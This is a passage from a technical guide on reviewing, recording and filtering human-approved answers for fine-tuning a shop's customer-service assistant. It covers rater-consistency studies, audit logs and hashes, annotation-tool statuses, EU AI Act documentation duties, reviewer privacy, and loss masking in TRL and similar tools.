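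The experiment doesn't measure whether people would make the same choice again. The swap came after the choice, so it wouldn't alter a label already saved. Many of the choices probably didn't matter much to participants, who matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also notes that professional platforms often keep both answers on screen and that professional annotators may perform differently. A reviewer who has just recorded that A passes on accuracy and B fails would probably notice if the page showed B as their choice, because one answer is no and the other is yes. Wu didn't test pairs under a rubric like this.

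The result is more relevant to written reasons. People can write a fluent reason for a choice they didn't make, so a plausible reason doesn't prove that the reviewer judged carefully. The shop should ask for the reason while both answers are visible and have the reviewer name the deciding criterion.

Wu also trained reward models after randomly swapping some labels. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% swapped it fell by 4.5. Good accuracy therefore doesn't show that the training labels were right. Wu regards this as a warning, because the average score gap between better and worse answers shrank much faster. The gap halved when about 16% of labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for a larger one. But the small loss of accuracy is also somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that random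 mistakes largely cancel out.

### What removing inconsistent raters changes

Unstable labels do more harm if they are biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such a bias in ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people each used their own values to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They report that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict (harmful if rated above 50) on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also rated requests about 13 points higher on average.

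The 18.6% is probably too high. In the detailed results, which simulate panels of five raters, 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters. Another 11 changed when the panels came only from the less consistent half, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. The filter also removed half the raters, not just a few careless ones, and Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many verdicts would have changed if they had removed half at random. Verdicts were also easy to change because Li and colleagues had deliberately chosen mostly borderline requests.

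A more serious problem is how the researchers defined inconsistency. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. The researchers instead measured how much a person's ratings varied across different requests on the same theme, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. But Li and colleagues had designed the requests to range from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who gives 10 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for a stranger's medical records can look less consistent than someone who gives both 90. People may therefore be counted as inconsistent for drawing sensible distinctions, which could also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter.

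Reworded requests provide better evidence of instability. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For two similar requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor, one person gave ratings of 100 and then 0. The average ratings for these two requests were 80 and 65, so the wording shifted people's ratings in a shared direction, and adding more raters wouldn't remove the difference. On two harmless questions about bank executives' education, only 5% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart.

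One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and a careful rater might see real differences between them. Raters also scored by their personal values on a 100-point scale, so the percentages are weak evidence about yes-or-no checks against a returns policy. Wording could still affect the shop's reviewers. To test this, the shop could rewrite a wrong answer in a more confident tone, without changing its content, and see whether reviewers become more likely to pass it as accurate.

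### Distress as a possible shared cause

Reviewers could also share a bias because they work under the same conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained strain, for example from reading distressing material, may lead reviewers to favour answers that immediately validate a user's feelings and postpone practical advice. They cite evidence of psychological strain among content moderators but have no direct evidence that such strain has altered preference labels.

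The mathematics shows why such an effect would matter if it exists. Suppose a share f of labels comes from reviewers under strain, and strain raises the probability that they prefer the validating answer by δ. Then

shift in the overall preference = f × δ

If 20% of labels come from reviewers under strain, and strain shifts their preference by δ = 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce this shift. In the Bradley-Terry model, a change from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two answers' scores. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, and agreement might rise, because reviewers under the same strain would lean the same way.

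Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished models that would collect at least five answers to each of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. The auditors would measure, among other things, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation it offers relative to advice. If a model gives early and extensive validation mainly to distressed users, that would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit a deliberate decision by the developer to make the model comforting.

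Their planned pilot can't separate these explanations. It compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose preference training used new comparisons judged by another AI model, GPT-4o. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, but not whether human distress affects labels. Testing that would require a controlled experiment or records linking reviewers' labels to their working conditions. As a first step, the shop could have reviewers judge a set of pairs before and after their usual turn at answering angry customers. Other reviewers could judge the same pairs twice without that turn in between, for comparison.

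### Agreement with a written standard

A developer that wants reviewers to apply its written standard can reasonably answer much of this evidence by saying that it doesn't need reviewers with settled personal preferences. Mina's label is right if it follows the card and the returns policy, even if she has no opinion about how long a shop should accept opened headphones or changes her mind every week.

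An experiment by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, supports this reply. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feelings | 73.9% | 0.20 |
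| A question about whether the post met the criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the group with detailed guidelines probably held views as varied as the others did, but its members could still apply one standard consistently. The short definition didn't help, so reviewers need rules that settle actual cases, not just an instruction to set their opinions aside.

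The labels need to match the standard, which the shop can check by having the manager who wrote the returns policy label a fresh sample. If Mina and Joe agree with each other on 95 of 100 items but each agrees with the manager on only 80, they probably share a reading of the card that the manager didn't intend, and the shop couldn't have seen this from their agreement with each other.

The reply doesn't remove the need for stable judgements. If Mina gives the same draft two different labels under the same version of the card, at least one is wrong. Röttger and colleagues also point out that no guidelines cover every case, so reviewers use their own judgement in the cases left out. The evidence on unstable preferences is most relevant to those cases.

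Agreement with a standard also does not show that the standard is good. If the law gave customers 21 days to return opened goods, every label could match the shop's card while the assistant misled customers about their rights. The labels would be a valid measure of the shop's policy but not of what customers are entitled to.

### When to keep disagreement

Röttger and colleagues recommend deciding before labelling starts whether labellers should all apply one standard or give their own beliefs. If they are applying one standard, a disagreement means that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. When labellers give their own beliefs, merging the labels into one verdict discards the differences the developer wanted to record, and an agreement figure can at best show how subjective the task is.

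Three reviewers are too few to represent the public's beliefs about a question such as eating meat, whether or not they agree. Röttger and colleagues estimate that recording beliefs properly takes dozens or even hundreds of people from the relevant population for each item, and they cite one project that used 641 annotators for only 15 examples.

It can also be hard to tell a real difference of opinion from noise. Li and colleagues treat the disagreements in PluriHarms as information about people's values, while Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the same ratings may not reflect real preferences. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted ratings better when adapted to individual raters, which suggests that personal differences persist from one request to the next. But the raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7%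 when the analysis included combinations of traits. Most of the variation came from the requests themselves, which limits how large these figures could be. Having people judge the same requests again would help settle the argument, because a disagreement that persists is more likely to be worth keeping.

Storing every label doesn't ensure that a trained model will reflect the disagreement. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell prove that standard preference learning implicitly combines differing views by Borda count, a voting rule based on how often each option ranks above the others. This rule can ignore how much people care. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 point from a blunt answer and the other 40% lose 5 points. The blunt answer wins the vote, although it makes users 1.4 points worse off on average.

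Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A developer can then see when an answer divides people and treat it more cautiously. In their experiments, this made chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules.

The shop has little reason to preserve a disagreement over whether opened headphones can be returned after 20 days. But if customers are consistently divided between a plain reply and a warmer one, and both pass the card, the shop can approve both as targets and record the split without declaring either better.

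## Recording review decisions

Suppose the shop's assistant starts telling customers that they can return opened goods after 20 days. The shop searches its training answers and finds one that could have taught the mistake. To learn how it got there, the shop needs to know who approved it, what they saw on the screen and which version of the card they used. The reviewer may have left by then, so the shop needs a record that someone else can understand.

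| What to record | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|
| The customer's exact message and the version of the returns policy on the screen | Tell a careless reviewer from one who had an outdated policy |
| The exact text of the answer and its hash (explained below) | Show which wording the reviewer accepted |
| Who or what wrote the draft, with the model version | Find other answers from a model that turns out to be faulty |
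| The version of the card | Know which labels to recheck when a rule changes |
| A code for each reviewer | Check that two approvals came from two people |
| Each reviewer's verdict on every criterion, before any discussion | Calculate agreement |
| A short reason that names the deciding criterion | Understand a surprising verdict |
| The text before and after each edit, and who made it | See whether an edit changed more than the editor meant it to |
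| Any adjudication, with the adjudicator's reason | Tell a disputed approval from an undisputed one |
| The status after each step, and the time | Put the steps in order |

The shop should add to this record and never overwrite it. Label Studio, a widely used annotation tool from HumanSignal, works this way in its paid Enterprise edition. According to HumanSignal's *List all annotation history items for annotation*, the tool logs every submission, update, acceptance and rejection with the user and the time, and it also logs the deletion of a review. If a reviewer corrects an annotation, the review points to the versions before and after, as HumanSignal's *Create review* shows.

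### What a hash can show

A hash is a fixed-length string that a program calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters. The same text always has the same hash, but changing "14" to "30" in the repaired headphones answer would produce a different one. The shop can store the hash when a reviewer approves an answer and calculate it again before training. If the two hashes differ, somebody changed the text after the approval.

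A "last edited" field is less dependable than a hash calculated from the text, which would reveal any change. Encord, another annotation company, warns that its tool updates the fields for the last editor and the time only when someone makes the change in its label editor. If a program changes the label, somebody has to update those fields by hand.

The hash should cover the customer's message as well as the answer. "You have had your headphones for 20 days" is right for one customer and wrong for another who has had them for ten, so approving the answer for one message shouldn't approve it for the other. The shop also has to stop writers from altering the stored hashes, because anyone who can replace both the text and its hash can hide an edit.

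A hash also cannot show that an answer is still correct. If the shop extends its limit for opened goods to 21 days, the approved headphones answer becomes wrong even though its text is unchanged, so the record needs to include the policy version too.

### Six statuses

The status always refers to the answer's current text.

| Status | Meaning | Permitted next status |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Nobody has submitted this text for review | In review, withdrawn |
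| In review | The text is waiting for one or more verdicts | Approved, needs changes, rejected, draft after an edit, withdrawn |
| Needs changes | Reviewers have refused the text but named a small repair | Draft, withdrawn |
| Rejected | Reviewers have refused the text, and a small repair won't be enough | Draft, withdrawn |
| Approved | Reviewers have accepted this exact text under a named version of the card | Draft after an edit, in review after a change to the card or policy, withdrawn |
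| Withdrawn | Nobody may use the answer as a target | None |

An answer can be approved only from "in review", and any edit returns it to "draft". Nobody may edit a withdrawn answer. Even a corrected comma sends an answer back, because otherwise someone would have to decide which edits are harmless, and that decision is itself a review. Deleting the word "No" can remove an answer's verdict, and checking a two-sentence answer again takes seconds.

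Some tools are less strict. Snorkel AI's *Walkthrough for reviewers* explains that a reviewer can change labels after committing them and commit again, which updates the time but leaves the status at "Completed". This is reasonable when a reviewer makes the change, since the second commit is a new decision. But the status alone doesn't show that the first decision was different.

A missing decision must not count as approval either. A reviewer may have skipped a draft, gone on holiday or lost their work in a software fault. Skipped drafts are likely to be harder than average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are defective and reviewers never reach 50 drafts, of which 20 are defective. If they catch 80% of the defective drafts in the rest and wrongly reject 5% of the good ones, as in the earlier example, 1.9% of the answers they approve are defective. Counting the 50 unread drafts as approved would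 raise that to 4.0%.

The safe default is to mark annotations made from a model's predictions as unreviewed. Striveworks' *Annotation review status* describes this default in the company's data-labelling software, where each prediction that a user turns into an annotation starts as "Needs Review".

### The record for answer A

The customer writes, "Can I return opened headphones after 20 days? Please answer in two sentences." The reviewers use version 3 of the card and version 5 of the returns policy. Mina, Joe and Ana appear as R1, R2 and R3, and the shop's writer as W1. The answer goes through three versions, whose hashes are written here as H1 to H3.

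| Text | Wording | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Thank you for your question. We take back opened goods for 14 days. You opened your headphones and have had them for 20. So we cannot take them back." | H1 |
| 2 | "We take back opened goods for 14 days. You opened your headphones and have had them for 20." | H2 |
| 3 | "No, we take back opened goods only within 14 days. You have had your headphones for 20." | H3 |

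| Time | Text | Who | Entry | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | 1 | Assistant, model version 2 | Writes the answer | Draft |
| 09:05 | 1 | W1 | Submits it | In review |
| 09:20 | 1 | R1 | Accuracy yes, instructions no, style yes. "Four sentences. The customer asked for two." | In review |
| 09:40 | 1 | R2 | Yes to all three. "Correct and polite." | In review |
| 10:15 | 1 | R3 | Adjudicates: instructions no. "R1 is right. Half the sentences have to go." | Rejected |
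| 10:25 | 2 | W1 | Deletes the first and last sentences | Draft |
| 10:30 | 2 | W1 | Submits it | In review |
| 10:50 | 2 | R1 | Accuracy yes, instructions yes, style no. "Start with the verdict." | In review |
| 10:55 | 2 | R2 | Accuracy yes, instructions yes, style no. "The customer has to work out the answer." | Needs changes |
| 11:05 | 3 | W1 | Opens with "No" and shortens the second sentence | Draft |
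| 11:10 | 3 | W1 | Submits it | In review |
| 11:30 | 3 | R1 | Yes to all three. "Correct, and two sentences." | In review |
| 11:35 | 3 | R2 | Yes to all three. "The verdict comes first." | Approved |

Rejecting text 1 as a target doesn't affect the preference label "A over B", which still refers to that text.

If the shop kept only the last line, it would see only an approved answer. The earlier entries show that Joe overlooked the customer's request for two sentences. One miss means little, but if he has twenty in a month, the shop may want to show the customer's instructions more prominently or recheck answers that he approved alone.

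For the same reason, the shop should keep individual votes after taking a majority. A combined label can be one that nobody chose, as when Wang and colleagues averaged votes and got ties. Someone who later prefers majority voting would need the separate votes to find the winner. Keeping votes separate also lets the shop remove one person's votes and recalculate the result, for instance after finding that Joe worked from an old policy for a week.

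### What "done" means in two annotation tools

A team would probably record review decisions in existing software. In both Label Studio and the open-source tool Argilla, an answer can reach the final status without anyone approving it, so that status alone doesn't show that a reviewer approved the answer.

| | Label Studio Enterprise | Argilla |
|---|---|---|
| Status of an item | Initial, Annotating, Needs Review, In Review, Done | Pending, completed |
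| What the tool records about each person's work | Whether a reviewer accepted, fixed and accepted, or rejected it | Whether the response is a draft, submitted or discarded |
| What the last status means | No required annotation or review is outstanding | Enough people have submitted a response |

HumanSignal's *Review annotations in Label Studio* describes a review step in which reviewers can choose Accept, Fix & Accept, or Reject. Fix & Accept lets one person edit and approve an annotation in a single step, which is fine for cutting an unnecessary sentence but not for changing an answer from "yes" to "no".

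"Done" also covers items that were never reviewed. Under HumanSignal's *Project settings*, a manager can send 80% of finished tasks to reviewers, and the other 20% go straight to Done. Tasks also go straight to Done if the manager restricts reviewers to manually assigned tasks and then assigns nobody. A rejected item can be Done as well. HumanSignal's *Project and task state management* explains that, by default, one review completes a task, whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the work. New projects don't send rejected work back unless someone changes the setting.

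HumanSignal's *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments* states that a project can be 100% annotated without anyone having reviewed it, and that the free edition has no review step. HumanSignal's *Export annotations and data from Label Studio* lists an "Only reviewed tasks" option, which can mislead a hurried user because a reviewed task may have been rejected. The shop should therefore select answers by the reviewer's verdict, not the task's status.

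Even the reviewer's verdict can mislead when a team uses it to judge writers. Label Studio's acceptance score counts work as accepted even if the reviewer fixed it first, so a writer whose every draft needed repair could score 100%.

Argilla is simpler. Argilla's *Distribute the annotation task among the team* explains that a record becomes completed once it has a minimum number of submitted responses, which is one by default. The shop can add an approval step by asking reviewers to choose "approve", "needs changes" or "reject". With a minimum of two, "completed" would mean that two people have given a verdict, and a program would still have to check what the verdicts were. The shop can't change the minimum after the first response arrives.

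Label Studio Enterprise is the better fit for a team that needs built-in review. Argilla keeps separate responses from several people, which suits preference labels, but it is unlikely to gain its own approval step. According to its project page, the original authors have moved on and the tool will get bug fixes but no new features.

### Auditing the approved answers

A complete record shows that someone approved every answer, but not how many approvals were mistakes. To estimate that number, the team can draw approved answers at random and have different reviewers check them without seeing the earlier verdicts.

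Suppose auditors check 300 answers and find no defects. If a share p of the whole pool is defective, the chance of that result is

chance of finding none = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the pool is defective. Dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives a quick approximation of this limit. Stricter limits soon require checking many more answers.

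| Limit on the defective share | Answers to check, with no defects found |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One defect among the 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%. The auditors can't correct these defects and then report a clean sample, because the rest of the pool still contains similar mistakes. The shop would have to fix the cause and draw a new sample.

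The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every defect. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the defective share at about 1.2%. If they catch 30%, roughly the rate implied by the simulation with physicians, the limit is 3.3%. If the auditors use the same outdated policy as the reviewers, they could check the entire pool and find no defects. The shop can estimate the auditors' catch rate with planted faults, as it does for reviewers.

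An overall limit on the error rate can hide a small topic in which every answer is defective. Suppose a pool of 10,000 answers includes 60 about gifts without a receipt, all of them defective. They make up 0.6% of the pool, and a random sample of 300 has a 16% chance of missing every one. If gifts matter to the shop, it should audit those answers separately.

When auditors find a defect, the team can use the record to look up other answers with the same reviewer, draft model or card version, and withdraw the bad ones.

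### What documentation practice and EU law require

Voluntary documentation usually describes a dataset as a whole. Gebru and colleagues first proposed one well-known format, *Datasheets for Datasets*, in 2018. Standard Intelligence's *Dataset documentation* lists seven sections in a datasheet: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and cleaning, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The shop's datasheet could explain that two people judged each answer and that Ana settled disputes. It wouldn't show who approved the headphones answer, so the shop needs both a datasheet and a record of who approved each answer.

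The EU's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Its data rules, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, cover data preparation, including annotation and labelling. Developers must also address the assumptions they make about what the data are supposed to measure, which is the question of validity from the previous section. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. (The Commission's own summary leaves out that qualification, but the summary isn't legally binding.)

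The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file for such a system to describe where the data came from, how the developer selected them and which labelling procedures it used. The people responsible must also date and sign test reports. Neither provision requires a signed record of each label, but a developer without such records might struggle to show that its reviewers followed the procedure described in the file.

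These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Agent Liability EU lists the Annex III areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An assistant that answers questions about returns isn't in any of these areas. If the shop trained a system to screen job applicants, the shop would probably have to comply.

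Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties since August 2025. Annex XI, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, requires them to document the type and origin of their data, the number of data points, and how they obtained, selected and curated the data. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires them to give companies that build on the model a shorter account of the data's type, origin and curation. These lists don't mention labelling by name. Open Future (2024), a European policy organisation, proposed a template for training-data summaries that would also include annotation methods and details of any crowdsourcing.

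For the shop, then, the case for detailed records is mostly practical. It needs them to find and undo its own mistakes.

### Reviewers' privacy

The same records let a manager watch people closely. Label Studio's history can include when someone started a task and how long they took, and a manager can set the tool to pause annotators whose acceptance score falls too low. Written reasons can also be sensitive, because a reviewer who explains their verdicts on abortion or immigration may reveal their politics.

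A stable code for each reviewer, such as R2, lets the shop tell whether the same person edited and approved an answer, estimate anyone's error rate, and find every label from the week of the outdated policy, all without recording names. Removing all identities would protect reviewers best, but the shop could then do none of this. The shop should assign codes at random rather than by hashing email addresses, because anyone with the staff list can hash every address and look for a match.

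A code does not make a reviewer anonymous. With only three reviewers, a colleague could recognise Joe from his working hours or turns of phrase. The codes also remain personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as long as the shop keeps the list that links them to names. One or two people outside the review team could hold that list and open it only for a stated purpose, such as investigating a serious error.

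The shop can also keep less information about its reviewers. Tracing an approval requires the order of decisions but rarely the exact minute, so after a few weeks the shop could replace the times with step numbers and a date. Using different codes for each project would stop anyone from building a profile of Joe across all his work. The training file needs no reviewer codes, and Label Studio has an export option that removes user details. The shop should use that option only on the exported copy and keep the codes in its own record, because without them nobody can tell whether two approvals came from two people.

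## Letting only approved answers into supervised training

With a complete record, the shop knows which texts its reviewers approved, but it needs two gates to ensure that fine-tuning uses only those texts. An export rule selects examples from the record by status, and a loss mask selects the tokens within each example that the model learns to produce. The shop needs both because an approved answer usually comes with the customer's message, instructions to the assistant and often earlier replies that nobody reviewed.

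### The export rule

A program should copy an answer into the fine-tuning file only if it meets four conditions:

1. Its status is "approved".
2. The hash of the customer's message and the answer, calculated again at export, matches the one stored at approval.
3. The approval refers to the current card and the current returns policy.
4. The reviewer saw everything that the model will learn to write.

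If any of this information is missing, the program leaves the answer out. The shop will lose a few good examples this way, but that does less harm than teaching the model a wrong return period.

Reasoning text can easily break the last condition. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and their training data often includes both. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used fine-tuning tool, shows how to prepare a medical dataset whose targets each contain a long chain of thought followed by the response. A reviewer who saw only the response has approved only part of that target. But Together AI's *Data preparation*, a guide from a company that fine-tunes models for customers, warns that training a reasoning model without reasoning data can make it reason worse. The shop should either have its reviewers read the reasoning or choose a model that answers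 directly. A direct-answer model seems sufficient for questions about returns.

### The masked loss

Let m_t be 1 if token t belongs to an assistant message whose current text is approved, and 0 otherwise. Then

masked loss = −[sum of m_t × ln p(token t, given all earlier tokens)] ÷ [sum of m_t]

This formula gives the average penalty over the tokens with weight 1. AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* gives the same formula with general weights, and Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* describes using weights of 0 and 1 to select the assistant messages to train on. The shop adds the rule that only approval can set the weight to 1.

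Suppose the shop exports this conversation from its live chat:

| Message | Tokens | Approved? | m_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message (standing instructions to the assistant) | 20 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Customer's first question | 40 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Assistant's first reply | 60 | No, nobody reviewed it | 0 |
| Customer's second question | 30 | Not applicable | 0 |
| Assistant's second reply | 50 | Yes | 1 |

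Training on all the assistant's tokens would use 110 tokens, of which 60, or 55%, were never reviewed. The correct mask uses 50.

Someone reading the training log probably wouldn't notice the mistake. If the average penalty is 0.8 on the unreviewed reply and 0.5 on the approved one, the loss over all assistant tokens is (60 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5) ÷ 110 = 0.66, and the correctly masked loss is 0.5. Both losses are plausible, and both would fall during training.

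A masked message still affects training because the model receives it as context for what follows. If an earlier, unreviewed reply wrongly promises a 30-day return period and the approved reply says 14 days without correcting the error, the model is trained to contradict itself. The reviewer should see the whole conversation before approving the last reply, and the hash should cover all of it.

### What TRL's two settings do

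TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for post-training, has two settings that control which tokens count toward the loss in supervised fine-tuning. According to the documentation for version 1.12.0, `assistant_only_loss` is off by default, and turning it on limits the loss to assistant messages. The default for `completion_only_loss` depends on the data format: only the completion counts if each example has a prompt and a completion (the text that should follow the prompt), but everything counts if each example is a single list of messages.

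For the shop's conversation, the settings give these results:

| How the shop supplies the conversation | Setting | Tokens that count | Unreviewed assistant tokens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of messages | Defaults | 200 | 60 |
| One list of messages | `assistant_only_loss=True` | 110 | 60 |
| Approved reply as the completion, the rest as the prompt | Defaults | 50 | 0 |
| Approved reply as the completion, the rest as the prompt | `completion_only_loss=False` | 200 | 60 |

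In the first row, the model even learns to write the customer's questions.

`assistant_only_loss` also depends on the chat template, a small program that joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each of them. The template must have the markers "generation" and "endgeneration" around the assistant's words, but many published templates lack them. For model families it recognises, TRL replaces the template with a corrected one. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* lists Llama 3, Gemma, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and several versions of Qwen among these families. For other models, developers have to check the template themselves.

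TRL sometimes rejects the setting. In the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a user training Qwen3.5 on text alone got an error because TRL treated the model as one for images and text. The error disappeared once the user passed the text tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) directly to the trainer. John6666, who suggested this fix, argued that an error is better than silently training on the wrong tokens.

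One setting selects text by its author and the other by its position. Neither depends on approval, so a rejected reply with the right author or position counts as much as an approved one.

Other tools have different defaults. Together AI counts all assistant messages in an ordinary chat, which gives 110 tokens here. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 201* explains that its tool, Tinker, counts only the last assistant message, which gives 50. The same file could train a model on 200, 110 or 50 tokens, depending on which tool the shop uses. Tinker's default is right for this conversation only because the approved reply comes last. If the two replies changed places, the model would learn only from the unreviewed one.

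### Marking the approved reply

The simplest solution is the prompt-completion format. The export program cuts the conversation off after the approved reply, makes that reply the completion and puts everything before it in the prompt. TRL then counts the right 50 tokens by default.

The program has to choose the reply based on whether it was approved. Code in another forum thread, *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, uses the final message of each conversation as the completion and stops if an assistant didn't write that message. This is a sensible format check, but an unreviewed final reply would pass it.

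A conversation with two approved replies needs two examples. If reviewers had also approved the first reply above, one example would have 120 tokens and the other 200, so the model would process 320 tokens instead of 200. For short customer chats, the extra computing hardly matters.

Some training services offer a weight for each message instead. Together AI accepts 0 or 1, so the shop can give the approved reply a 1 and every other message a 0. Fireworks AI's *Weighted Training*, a guide to reinforcement fine-tuning, describes the same two values as a way to filter messages. Fireworks treats an assistant message without a weight as a 1, so an export program that writes weights only for the messages it has checked would let the unchecked ones into training. The program should write an explicit 0 for each of those.

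Both companies also offer a weight for a whole example, under the same name. This weight scales how much the example affects training and can be a fraction. A doubtful conversation with a weight of 0.1 still trains the model on everything in it, but more weakly. Fireworks AI also allows negative weights, which train the model away from the example.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* also describes message weights. In its example, a chatbot that is supposed to be sarcastic first answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France. That reply gets a weight of 0, and the sarcastic version that the user then requests gets a weight of 1. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to organisations that hadn't used it before, and its remaining active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

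A team that wants full control can set the mask token by token. TRL and Together AI both accept data already split into tokens, with a label for each token, and ignore every position labelled −100. The team's program then has to track which message each token came from. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes a library that records this, so developers don't have to write a separate parser for each model family. Tinker can also read a training flag on each message.

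The prompt-and-completion format seems better for the shop because anyone can open the file and see what the model will learn to write, whereas a token mask is a long list of numbers.

### Leaks and how to test for them

Unapproved text can still get past both gates. The shop can plant a known fault of each kind in a small test file and check that the software catches it.

| Leak | Test | Correct result |
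|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an answer after approval | Change one comma in a copy of an approved answer | The export refuses the copy |
| A rejected answer, or the winner of a comparison, becomes a target | Search the finished file for the original answers A and B | Neither appears as a completion |
| A model paraphrases an approved answer | Add a paraphrase that has inherited the status "approved" | The export refuses it, because its hash matches no approval |
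| The template changes the text or marks the wrong part | Turn only the tokens that count back into text | The result is the approved answer and the marker that ends it |
| The software cuts off a long example | Add an example over the length limit | The program reports it and leaves it out |

Preference data can easily end up as supervised training targets because the file formats look alike. Together AI labels the two answers in a comparison "preferred" and "non-preferred", and describes the preferred one as the ideal response. Answer A would go in that field, although its four sentences are far from ideal. Another common format has one answer per row, marked good or bad. In an example from Dria, the "completion" column gives 59 as the answer to "What is 3 times 20?", and only a separate label shows that it is wrong. A program that reads the prompt and completion columns but ignores the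 label would train the model to give that wrong answer.

The format gives little protection, as an example in the TRL manual shows. The example demonstrates completion-only training with a dataset named after KTO, a preference method that learns from answers marked good or bad. The code doesn't check for these marks. This is harmless in a demonstration, but someone could copy the code for real training.

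Paraphrasing can expand a small set of approved answers with little effort, but each paraphrase has to be reviewed as a new draft before it becomes a training target. A model might rewrite the repaired headphones answer as "No, our return period is 14 days. You have had your headphones for 20." This reads well but omits the word "opened", so a model trained on it could turn away customers with unopened goods. Paraphrasing the customer's message can also introduce errors. If "opened headphones" becomes "headphones", the approved answer may no longer be right.

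Chat templates can alter the text between approval and training. Hugging Face gives an example in which a Qwen3 model calls a calculator. The original template adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's message but drops it once the calculator's result follows. TRL's corrected template keeps the block whether or not the result follows. XTuner's *Chat Template Description* covers a template that deletes the reasoning from every assistant message except the last. Such changes may be harmless, but the team can judge that only by looking at the final text.

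John6666's test checks the mask with a few lines of code. It takes one prepared example, drops every token labelled −100 and turns the rest back into words. If part of the customer's question appears, the mask is wrong. Tinker's tutorial prints every token of a sample conversation next to its weight, which is easier to read. By default, 32 of the conversation's 100 tokens count toward the loss, and 47 count when the user selects all assistant messages.

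The same test catches a less obvious mistake in using TRL. If a developer supplies a function that formats each example before training, TRL treats the data as plain text, even if they arrived as prompts and completions. By default, every token then counts toward the loss. In the shop's conversation, the model would train on 200 tokens instead of 50.

Truncation removes text from the end, where the approved reply is. TRL's default limit is 1,024 tokens. If a long returns policy in the system message brings the whole prompt to 1,000 tokens, only 24 tokens of a 50-token reply remain. The model would learn the first half of the answer without the end-of-reply marker, and nobody approved that half on its own. A slightly longer prompt would leave none of the reply. The shop should raise the limit or drop the example.

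Packing, which combines several short examples into one block to save computing, can also cut text. One of TRL's packing methods fills each block completely and cuts examples in the middle, so the end of a reply may land in a different block from its question. TRL leaves packing off by default, while Together AI turns it on. The forum code above sensibly keeps packing off until the developer has checked the mask.

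Some services don't show customers the mask they use. In *Unable to get "weight" field to work*, a user of OpenAI's service put unusual text into a reply with a weight of 0, and reported that the trained model seemed to have learned it anyway. The user said they might have set it up wrong, and one forum post is weak evidence of a fault, but the method is useful. The shop could plant one nonsense word in replies with a weight of 0 and another in replies with a weight of 1, then see which of them the model produces. The second word is a control. Without it, the mask would seem to have worked even if the training run was too short to teach the model either word.

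The shop should repeat these tests whenever it updates its training software, since a new version can change a default. It should also store the exact training file with each model. If an auditor later withdraws an answer, the shop can tell which models were trained on it.

### What happens to the headphones answers

The record from the previous section contains three versions of answer A and one of answer B. Only one of these four texts becomes a training target.

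| Text | Fine-tuning data | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
| A as the assistant wrote it, in four sentences | No | Preferred answer |
| A after the first edit, without a clear "no" | No | No |
| A after the second edit: "No, we take back opened goods only within 14 days. You have had your headphones for 20." | Completion | No |
| B, which wrongly says yes | No | Rejected answer |

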